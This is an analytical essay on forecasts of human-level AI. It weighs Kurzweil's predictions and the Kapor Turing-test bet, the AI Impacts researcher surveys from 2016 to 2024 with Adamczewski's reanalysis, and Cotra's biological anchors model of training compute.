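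The 2045 date for the Singularity is harder to support than the 2029 date, because it requires many more doublings. If Kurzweil's figure of 1.35 × 10¹⁴ is the value for 2023 and it doubles every 16 months, each year's new machines would not be a billion times as powerful as all human brains until about 2067, even with the lower brain estimate and his assumed spending of $1 trillion a year. The 2024 book keeps the 2045 date but sets an easier target, an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of millions instead of the trillions he forecast in 2005. At the same pace, hardware equal to a million brains of 10¹⁴ would cost about $8,000 in 2045.

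### From hardware to intelligence

Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2011, confirming Kurzweil's forecast that supercomputers would reach that level early in the decade. This did not bring human-level AI, because nobody had a program that could make the machine think. Kurzweil had never claimed that hardware alone would be enough. *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, his 2008 article in Scientific American, describes processing power as necessary but not sufficient and software as the more important part.

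Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, attacked the argument at this point, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out his reasoning. The software would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Faster chips don't ensure that neuroscientists will make their discoveries on schedule. Science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain well enough by 2045, and Allen saw no sign of that.

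*Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces Kurzweil's answer to objections of this sort. He argued that a whole brain region often behaves more simply than the neurons in it, and that researchers already had working models of several dozen regions. He also argued that the brain's design can't be endlessly complicated, because the genome contains only about 30 to 100 million bytes of information. The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because a short set of instructions can produce a very complicated result, and cells, chemistry and years of experience all help to turn genes into a working adult brain.

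AI improved without a detailed map of the brain. Companies trained large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, and the networks learned language, programming and mathematics. Allen was right that brain science would be slow, but this mattered less than he thought. Kurzweil was wrong about how AI would advance but much closer to right about how capable it would become. He now credits networks with many layers, an idea from the 1960s that became practical only when computing was cheap enough. The price of a calculation fell by a factor of 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016.

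This supports the general idea that cheap computing leads to capable AI, but it doesn't support his calculation. His brain estimate covers the computing needed to run a mind. Training a modern AI takes far more computing than running it for a moment, so later models of AI timelines use estimates of training compute instead. The date when $1,000 buys as much computing as the brain estimate also has no special significance, because a company can spend billions. Kurzweil's reasons for 2029 have changed a great deal since 1999 but the date hasn't changed, which makes it hard to believe that it ever depended much on them.

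Even so, 2029 is not a bad guess. Kurzweil chose it when many researchers thought a machine would never pass the Turing test, and he points out that by May 2022 forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved to the same year. In December 2026, with three years left and AI already solving famous problems in mathematics, the date looks far less eccentric than it did in 1999.

### From intelligence to merger

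The last step is the one that resembles the NEORIS forecast. Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most higher thinking, to computers in the cloud. He expects AI will then extend people rather than compete with them. By 2045, he predicts, nearly all of a person's thinking will happen outside the skull.

Human-level AI could arrive without people merging with it. A company could sell it through a screen, as companies do today, and most customers might prefer that to brain surgery. Merger also requires safe implants or tiny robots that can reach millions of neurons, and regulators and patients willing to accept them. Cheaper computing helps with the design but does little to shorten a ten-year safety trial. A superhuman AI might invent the necessary medicine very quickly, but that is a further forecast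 with its own uncertainty.

Kurzweil's dates for biology and medicine give little reason for confidence. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would rise by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu puts the actual rise at the time at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had postponed the date for the faster rise by 18 years, from 2011 to 2029. He also wrote in Scientific American that he expected implants to improve people's senses, memory and thinking in the 2020s, but in late 2026 brain implants were still medical devices for patients.

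Even a complete merger of brains and machines would be evolution only in Kurzweil's broad sense. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs of information processing, from the first atoms to intelligence that spreads through space, and the merger is the fifth. It would not be biological evolution, because the children of people with cloud-connected brains would still be born with ordinary brains.

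### How his earlier predictions did

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. People who have checked these predictions have scored them very differently.

| Who graded | What they graded | Share judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions, mainly for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements about 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 statements | 30% |
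| 34 volunteers | 105 statements about 2019 | 24% |
| Luu | A list of predictions on Wikipedia | 7% |

Kurzweil counted 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. In another count, he credited himself with 102 out of 108.

Stuart Armstrong, an Oxford researcher who studied AI predictions, wanted graders with no stake in the result. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, he first marked ten predictions himself and found five more or less true. He then split the 2009 chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. The nine who responded judged 46% of the statements false or weakly false, and a second group, recruited through a volunteering website, put that share at 57%. Each group found slightly more than 10% impossible to decide. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable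 prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later used the predictions as a case study.

The 2019 predictions did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12% as true, 12% as weakly true, 10% as undecided, 15% as weakly false and 52% as false. Several of the worst failures concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether the caller was in the room. These failures were one mistake repeated, because Kurzweil believed that convincing virtual reality was close and predicted many of its consequences.

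Accuracy scores depend heavily on how graders divide the text into predictions. One passage predicts that intelligent roads will be in use by 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads remain conventional. A volunteer who graded it as two predictions marked the first false and the second true, for a score of 50%. Graded as one prediction, it would be false. The gap is wider for longer passages. If a prediction has four independent parts, each with a 70% chance of being right, grading the parts separately gives an expected score of 70%, while requiring all four to be right gives 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

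Vague wording gives graders more room for interpretation. Kurzweil often wrote that a technology would be "common" or "typical", and he seems to have counted some of these predictions as correct once the product was on sale, while others expected to see it in everyday use. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* complained that his predictions were hard to score at all. It also describes how Singularity University, which he helped to found and which traded on his reputation, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course on exponential technologies. That business gave him a reason to grade himself generously, though even an honest forecaster tends to read his predictions the way he meant them.

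The 7% is not really comparable with the other figures. Luu graded a different list, the one on Wikipedia that an admirer had cited in support of the 86%, and looked for clear successes. The volunteers' figures are probably the best estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy because they came from many people and from complete lists, but different grading rules could easily move them by ten points.

These percentages also don't account for how hard each prediction was to get right. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong told the volunteers to judge accuracy alone, and *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* gives "People will breath oxygen" as an example of a statement to mark as true. The prediction they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Nobody asked other people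 in 1999 to predict the same things either, so there is no comparison to show whether 24% is poor or remarkable.

The pattern of hits and misses is more useful than the total. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* who looked through the 2019 list thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. Speech recognition and translation apps did arrive, though later than he predicted. If the pattern holds, the 2029 date deserves more trust than the 2045 date, because it depends mostly on software, while the later date depends on getting computers into people's heads.

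### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Unlike most forecasts of human-level AI, the 2029 forecast has a written rule for deciding whether it was right. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

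*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the conditions of his bet. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, spending two hours with each. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer has to do at least as well as two of the three people. These conditions are much harder to meet than those behind most headlines about computers passing the test. In 2014, contest organisers announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil tried it, published the disappointing conversation and did not claim the money, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

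Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, got a far better result in 2025. Their judges chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of young person, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. ELIZA, a very simple program from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time.

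This was a real pass of a short test with ordinary judges. It doesn't settle the bet, because in two hours a judge can teach the candidate a new game, return to something it said an hour earlier, or set traps. The computer also has to hide its superhuman abilities since, as Kurzweil notes, solving any maths problem instantly would give it away. The models of 2026 have more of these abilities than GPT-4.5 had, and their makers mostly train them to admit to being AI, so somebody may have to build a contestant specially.

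The bet runs until 2029. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 85% chance that a computer would pass the Turing test under the bet's rules in time (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Kurzweil would then win fairly, on terms he accepted in 2002, but a pass alone would not show that he was right about human-level AI.

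## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

By 2019 NEORIS could have cited at least two surveys in which AI experts estimated when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a poll from 2012 and 2013 whose median respondent gave it a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016 with a much stricter definition, and the date for a 50% chance was 2061. The paper on that survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

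A careful author could have combined the two and written that experts gave human-level AI about an even chance of arriving by mid-century, though the date depended on how it was defined. That claim is weaker than "inevitable", but it includes a probability and can be traced to a source.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with almost identical questions each time. It is the longest-running survey of AI researchers, and people who say what "AI experts" expect are usually referring to it.

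### Who answers

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run all four rounds. Her team writes to every researcher it can find who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2016 and 2022 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The 2023 round added three conferences and a journal, which increased respondents from 738 to 2,778.

The team pays respondents $50 and sends many reminders. It also keeps the invitation vague so that it doesn't especially attract people who worry about AI. In 2023 the invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress".

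In the 2024 round, as Portfolio reports, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, compared with 15% in 2023. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 replies. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% but would predict only about 10% for a mailing list of this size. The 2024 rate is therefore normal for a large survey, although nine out of ten people invited did not reply.

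### From three answers to one curve

Respondents read the definition of HLMI, with instructions to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about "feasibility, not adoption". They also have to assume that science continues without a major disruption, such as a world war. Their HLMI dates are therefore conditional forecasts of capability.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimate how many years it will take until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half estimate how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years.

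The researchers then fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. Its curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, with one number that sets its shape and another that stretches it over time. Finally, they average everyone's probabilities for each year into a single curve. The published date is the year in which that curve reaches 50%.

Two invented respondents show how this works. An optimist says that HLMI is 10% likely within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. A sceptic thinks everything will take five times as long, and answers 15, 50 and 115 years. One gamma curve that fits both of them closely is

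*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*)e^(−*t*/*θ*)

where *t* is the number of years after the survey and *θ* is 6 for the optimist and 30 for the sceptic.

| Years after the survey | Optimist | Sceptic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 90 | almost 100% | 80% | 90% |

The average reaches 50% just after year 20, well before year 30, the midpoint between the dates when the two people's own forecasts reach 50%. This is because by year 20 the optimist is nearly certain and the sceptic already assigns a small probability. The later part of the average depends mostly on the sceptic's forecast, so it doesn't reach 90% until year 90. The combined curve is flatter than the optimist's and starts much earlier than the sceptic's, so it doesn't describe either person's forecast very well.

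Averaging the years directly would be worse, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. In the raw 2023 answers on when the full automation of labour would be 50% likely, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years, according to the reanalysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024).

### The four dates

| Round | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of full automation of labour |
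|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Later publications give the 2022 date as 2060 because the team cleaned the data slightly differently. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026, when they were 21 months old.

The forecast wait for HLMI fell by 27 years between the first round and the last. Eight of those years are time that passed between the rounds, and the other 19 are a change of opinion. *2022 ai expert survey results* described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, which is true of the wait, but six years had passed and the forecast date had moved only two years earlier.

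The 2023 curve passes 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, which puts the chance of HLMI by 2040 at roughly 40%. In the 2024 round, that chance must be a little under 50%.

These figures depend on how the question is put. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that in 2023 the forecasts of people given fixed probabilities reached an even chance of HLMI after 17 years, while the forecasts of people given fixed years reached it after 34. In the raw answers, people asked how long it would be until HLMI was 50% likely gave a median of 20 years, but people asked how likely HLMI was within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight.

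The survey also asked what would happen after HLMI, which bears on the claim that society will be transformed. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The median estimates for machines vastly better than people at every profession were 10% within two years and 60% within 30. So someone who shared these views and expected HLMI in 2038 would still think a dramatic acceleration by 2040 unlikely. Kurzweil's gap of 16 years between human-level AI and the Singularity does not differ greatly from these estimates, although his Singularity also requires people to merge with the machines.

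### Why full automation comes so much later

The 2023 survey's forecast for full automation was 69 years later than its forecast for HLMI, and in 2024 the gap was 56 years. Since jobs consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, so these forecasts are inconsistent. AI Impacts put the two questions to different random groups, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves.

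The survey's full-automation question uses the same phrase as the HLMI question to specify feasibility, not adoption. People could still easily take full automation to mean that companies have actually replaced their workers. Even Sarma and colleagues, who study these forecasts professionally, make this mistake when they write that the full-automation estimate requires "economic deployment".

The order of the questions may matter too. Before respondents estimate a date for full automation, they estimate dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they think will be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about the hardest jobs to automate, they will probably give a later date for all jobs. The most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56.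 AI researchers evidently thought their own kind of work would be automated last, although AI was strongest at that kind of work by late 2026.

In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that some people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They also note that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science will continue undisturbed, so fear of war or collapse could have contributed to the later date.

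That last explanation can't account for much of the gap. On Adamczewski's figures, the 2023 curve for full automation reaches 20% in 2051, when the curve for HLMI is a little above 50%. If the fear of disruption were the only difference, respondents would have to see about a 60% chance of a disaster big enough to delay full automation past 2051, and few people are that pessimistic. Misreading and question order seem more likely to have caused most of the gap, but nobody has settled the question with an experiment that changes one part of the wording at a time.

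The 2023 survey offers some support for treating the HLMI date as the real forecast and the full automation date as the anomaly. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human level their own field had covered since they joined it. Projecting that pace forward gave a median of 19 more years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. But HLMI requires every field to reach human level, including the slowest, so the median is too short. The HLMI answers also have problems. In 2023, respondents expected machines to be able to do every task three years before machines could solve a famous open problem in mathematics, and their forecast for the mathematics problem proved decades too late.

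### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Tom Adamczewski thinks the two questions are different framings of one question and should produce one answer. He pooled them with equal weight and used the median of the respondents' curves instead of the mean. He also replaced the gamma distribution with more flexible curves that pass exactly through each person's three points.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
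|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, Adamczewski | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His recalculation of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, close to the published 2116.

Changing the curve mattered least. Gamma curves can fit some respondents' answers badly. One respondent thought the event 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve made it 99.98% likely. Most of the fits were acceptable, though, and the combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves.

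The switch from mean to median matters more, and Adamczewski has very little confidence that it is an improvement. The median follows the middle respondent, so it isn't affected by how extreme the others are. It starts to rise later than the mean because a minority who expect HLMI very soon raise the mean in the early years. It reaches high probabilities sooner because another minority, who expect HLMI extremely late, if ever, hold the mean down in later years. The second minority's answers account for the year 2843 in the table.

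Pooling the questions is the most debatable choice. If both groups had the same event in mind, 2073 is a sensible compromise between two bad measurements. But if many respondents took full automation to mean adoption, 2073 averages the dates of two different events and is not a forecast of either. Adamczewski is only moderately confident about pooling. He has a good practical reason for it, though, since readers given two dates can choose the one they like.

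The estimate for 2040 depends heavily on how the survey answers are analyzed. The original HLMI curve gives a probability of roughly 40%, and Adamczewski's gives less than 20%, though both use answers from the same survey.

His most useful addition is probably the spread of opinion. A quarter of respondents gave automation less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. On full automation by 2080 or 2100, they split into two camps, one putting the chance near zero and the other near certainty. The narrow band around the published curves shows how precisely the survey measured the average answer, not how much respondents agreed. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

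The respondents may not have realised how much their forecasts differed. Only 10% said they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI. Yet among those who gave a year for an even chance of HLMI, 15% put it seven years away or less and 15% put it 50 or more years away.

### How 2047 became 2040

The paper on the 2023 survey gives 2047 as the median date for HLMI, but several outlets and summaries by AIMultiple, a technology research firm, reported it as 2040. A writer who relies on a summary copies its mistakes, and the next writer finds the same mistake in two sources.

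One way to get 2040 from the paper is to count only the respondents who were given fixed probabilities, which may be how the mistake began. They reached an even chance after 17 years, and 17 years after 2023 is 2040. For the respondents who were given fixed years, the date was 2057.

Giving the survey's date as 2040 instead of 2047 is a small error for a forecast this uncertain. It turns a chance of roughly 40% by 2040 into one of 50%. The greater harm is that a consultancy, a philosophers' poll and a survey of 2,778 AI researchers then all appear to point to the same year. Voice&Data had already put 2040 in its headline about the consultancy, NEORIS, but NEORIS gave no date for human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom's poll used an easier definition and gave a ten-year range that starts in 2040.

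Repetition makes the mistake worse. A reader who counts the paper and five articles that copied the mistake as six separate sources gets an average of 2041. All six report the same survey, but the correct date barely affects the average. The 2024 round then gave 2042, which makes the mistaken date seem like an accurate forecast.

A less obvious distortion is to report the survey's date for HLMI without its date for full automation. Adamczewski checked 20 works that cited the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only HLMI, and one gave both. The 2022 announcement also left the full-automation answers out of its headline date, but it acknowledged doing so "biasedly". AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* mistakenly presents the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the project's own 2023 round had over a thousand more respondents.

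### What the dates are worth

Critics have mostly attacked the survey over its questions about human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects it with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies that people who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else. This is a good answer about extinction, but it is weaker for the date forecasts, because someone could find the survey interesting simply because they expect HLMI soon.

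If anything, a representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date for HLMI. People who took their first degree in Asia expected it about 11 years earlier than other respondents did, but they were only 84% as likely as average to respond to the survey.

The survey also underrepresents researchers at the companies that build the most capable systems. It samples people who have published at certain venues, and these companies have been publishing less there. Their researchers see unreleased models, so they know things that other respondents don't. They may also expect faster progress than other respondents, just as the heads of their companies expect faster progress than the median expert on LEAP, a separate forecasting panel.

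Their absence probably doesn't change the date by much. If they should make up a tenth of the sample, and would all give HLMI a 90% chance by 2042 while everyone else averages 50%, including them would raise the combined chance to 54%. On a curve about as steep as the one for 2023, this would move the date when the chance reaches 50% forward by around two years. The loss of information is more serious, because a few people with better evidence have very little effect on an average across 1,580 respondents.

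Researchers' expertise also covers only part of the question, because the date of HLMI depends on investment, regulation and chip supply too. Their answers can be unreliable even about their own work. In the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if any one of five inputs, such as funding or researchers' effort, had been halved. They thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, but not by a wide margin, and that narrow margin is some evidence against Kurzweil's emphasis on cheap hardware. However, so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

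Grace does not claim that the dates are very accurate either. She argues in the FAQ that individual experts who disagree this widely must be fairly inaccurate on average, but that their guesses are still better than the unstated guesses governments would otherwise act on. The group average may well be more accurate than most of its members' forecasts, because errors in opposite directions cancel, though averaging does not remove errors that everyone shares.

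The fall of 13 years between 2022 and 2023 suggests that the earlier forecasts shared an error. Respondents from the old and new venues held similar views, and the change was far too large to be chance. Most of it must come from researchers changing their minds over about 15 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Forecasters may learn a great deal in that time, but if one good product can move the expected date of HLMI by 13 years, the earlier date can't have rested on much evidence, and the next surprise could move it just as far.

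In the same survey, the expected dates for 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, came forward by an average of only one year. Of the 18 tasks that the survey had also asked about in 2016, 15 had later dates in 2023, although the date for HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. Some of these delays were unavoidable, since any unfinished task that people had expected by 2020 had to get a later date. Even so, respondents probably based their HLMI dates on a general impression of how fast the field was moving, and that impression changed in 2023. They don't seem to have worked out those dates by asking when the hardest parts of HLMI would be finished.

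It is hard to say what the same people would answer in December 2026, but a new survey would probably give a year before 2042. The date has moved earlier in every round, and the 2024 respondents had not seen the past two years of progress. Extending the trend mechanically would be a mistake. If the date kept moving five years earlier each year, as it did between 2023 and 2024, a survey in 2027 would give 2027 as the date.

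The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent, but it was small and used a definition that is much easier to meet. Its respondents were more cautious about superintelligence, which it defined as a system far better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields. According to Playtech, 5.9% thought it already existed, 20.6% expected it in six to ten years, and 12.7% thought it would take more than 25 years.

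## The biological anchors model of computing needs

Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys didn't have to explain how they reached their dates, but Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast with all of its working. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computing it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) and when somebody could afford that much. The draft is more than 200 pages long and comes with a spreadsheet, so readers can change an assumption and see how the date changes.

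Epoch AI summarises the target as a single AI model that would match the Industrial Revolution in impact if people ran many copies of it. The calculation gives only the year when a developer could pay for the training. Building the model and putting it to use would take longer.

Kurzweil asked when $1,000 would buy a computer as fast as a human brain. Cotra instead asks about training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

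### The anchors

Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The amount of computing it took to "train" one is much less clear, so she uses six estimates, which she calls anchors.

The lifetime anchor starts from the number of operations a human brain performs in its first 32 years (about 10⁹ seconds), which is about 10²⁴. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, a figure she chose "somewhat arbitrarily", mainly because AI systems need far more data than people do. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, learned from as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. She also gives less probability to amounts of computing that companies could easily have tried already, since somebody would probably have built a transformative model if that much were enough. This raises the median to 10²⁸ operations.

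At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the operations of every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumes that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing 10⁴ operations a second. That gives 10²⁵ operations a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, or 10⁴¹ operations in total.

Three anchors start from the brain's speed and add what engineers know about training neural networks. The formula is

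training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

where *F* is the number of operations per second of experience and *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values in the network. *K* × *P*^α is the number of lessons the network needs in order to set them. *H* is the length of one lesson in seconds. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

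She centres *F* on 10¹⁶, ten times the brain's speed, and *P* on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's connections. With the values she uses in one example, *K* = 1,700 and α = 0.8, the network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ lessons. If each lesson lasts a year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes about 2 × 10³⁸ operations. Her median estimate for lessons of roughly that length is 10³⁸ operations.

Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a lesson, and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately. But she thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and that evolution had needed whole generations to select for good learners. On the other hand, human trainers can reward a promising step long before its results are known, and a long chain of reasoning consists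 of short steps that a network could practise separately. She therefore split this anchor into three, with short, medium and long lessons.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and lessons of a year or more, but cuts the number of parameters to 750 million, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among short genetic recipes for brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains.

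| Anchor | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, lessons of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, lessons of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, lessons of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | not estimated | 10% |

These amounts all assume the algorithms of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced model that year, had taken about 10²³ operations.

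Cotra gave the genome anchor little weight because nobody knew how to design such a compact network. She doubted that training would need as much computing as evolution, because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with far less. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if even the evolution anchor was too low.

### From operations to a date

Cotra then projects three trends, at rates listed in Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The price of computing halves every 2.5 years. Spending on the most expensive training run is $1 billion in 2025, then doubles about every two years until it nears 1% of the largest economy's output. Every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result.

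A simplified version of the calculation needs only one anchor. The one with nine-hour lessons is a natural choice, because adding up the weights from the top of the table reaches 50% halfway through it. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, which her price trend raises to 4 × 10¹⁷ by 2025. A budget of $1 billion then buys 4 × 10²⁶. She also assumed that better algorithms halve this anchor's requirement every two years, which lowers it from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 5 × 10³³ over the same five years. The remaining gap is a factor of 13 million, or 7.1 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

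Cheaper hardware closes the gap by 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, larger budgets by 0.15 and better algorithms by 0.15, for a total of 0.42. At that rate, the gap of 7.1 orders of magnitude would close in about 17 years, so the money would be enough in 2042. Cotra's full model reaches a 50% probability ten years later, in 2052, partly because its trends slow as they approach their limits. She rounded this to 2050.

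Faster algorithmic progress, applied from 2020 onwards, changes the answer a great deal.

| Gain from better algorithms | Gap in 2025 (orders) | Orders gained per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold every two years (Cotra) | 7.1 | 0.42 | 2042 |
| Threefold every year | 5.5 | 0.75 | 2032 |
| Sixfold every year | 4.0 | 1.05 | 2029 |

The model is about as sensitive to algorithms as to the other two trends, since doubling the pace of any one of the three brings the date forward to between 2036 and 2038. Algorithms matter most because later data showed that Cotra's rate for them was the least accurate of the three. The date also depends on the choice of anchor. With her original trends, 30-second lessons give a date of about 2034 and year-long lessons about 2050.

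The table also leaves out Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic progress. For the anchor with nine-hour lessons, she assumed that better algorithms would never reduce the requirement by more than a factor of 1,000. With that ceiling, all three rows give 2043, because faster rates only reach the ceiling sooner, and hardware and budgets still have to close the rest of the gap. Anyone who corrects her rate therefore also has to raise the ceiling.

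### The 2022 revision

Two years later, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives a 15% chance of it by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050.

One reason was that she now required less of the model. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since that would quickly produce systems able to do the rest. She also decided that such a model might not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, which made training on short tasks look more promising. AI had also improved faster on some tests than forecasters expected.

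Cotra also corrected her estimate of the price of computing. She had used the rental price of an old chip, while large companies had newer chips at a discount and got more computation out of them, which made computing almost ten times cheaper than she had assumed. On the simplified calculation, this moves the date by only a little over two years, so most of the ten-year revision must have come from elsewhere. Some of it came from changing what the forecast was about, so a reader who treats 2050 and 2040 as dates for the same event will overestimate how much Cotra had learned about the speed of progress.

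Cotra has since estimated an even chance that a milestone considerably weaker than transformative AI will be reached by 2031 or 2032, so that date isn't directly comparable with the other two either.

### Whether brains are the right comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who founded the forum LessWrong, rejected the whole method. He saw no reason to use the brain's operations to estimate what a machine of a different design would need. He also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. *Biological Anchors* (2022), by the blogger Scott Alexander, paraphrases Yudkowsky as complaining that people keep making such estimates, and that one published two years before the end of the world would still put AGI 30 years away.

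The history gives this some support. According to the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecasting model, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 revised this to 2040. His two forecasts were 22 and 41 years ahead, and Kurzweil's and Cotra's were both 30, for an average of 31 years. But in Alexander's account, Cotra's defenders reply that her method would also have given about 2050 if someone had applied it in earlier years, and since 2020 the date has moved earlier, whereas a method that always gave the same wait would have moved it later.

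Another defence is that the model was meant to put a limit on the date of transformative AI, not to predict the year. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. Training one enormous network is a brute-force way to build transformative AI. If that would work by about 2050, a cleverer approach could work sooner, so Yudkowsky's expectation of a new approach is a reason to treat 2050 as a rough upper limit. This is a good defence of the method, but Cotra's report gave a median, and readers quoted it as the year to expect.

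The brain comparison is also difficult to check. Cotra worked out that the AI models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and substantially less capable than mice, and she thought this was not obviously wrong. But it is hard to say what result would have been obviously wrong, because nobody knows how to compare a bee's abilities with those of a model that writes English. Epoch AI later built a similar model that uses scaling laws instead of the brain comparison to estimate an upper limit on the computing needed.

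### Freedom in choosing the inputs

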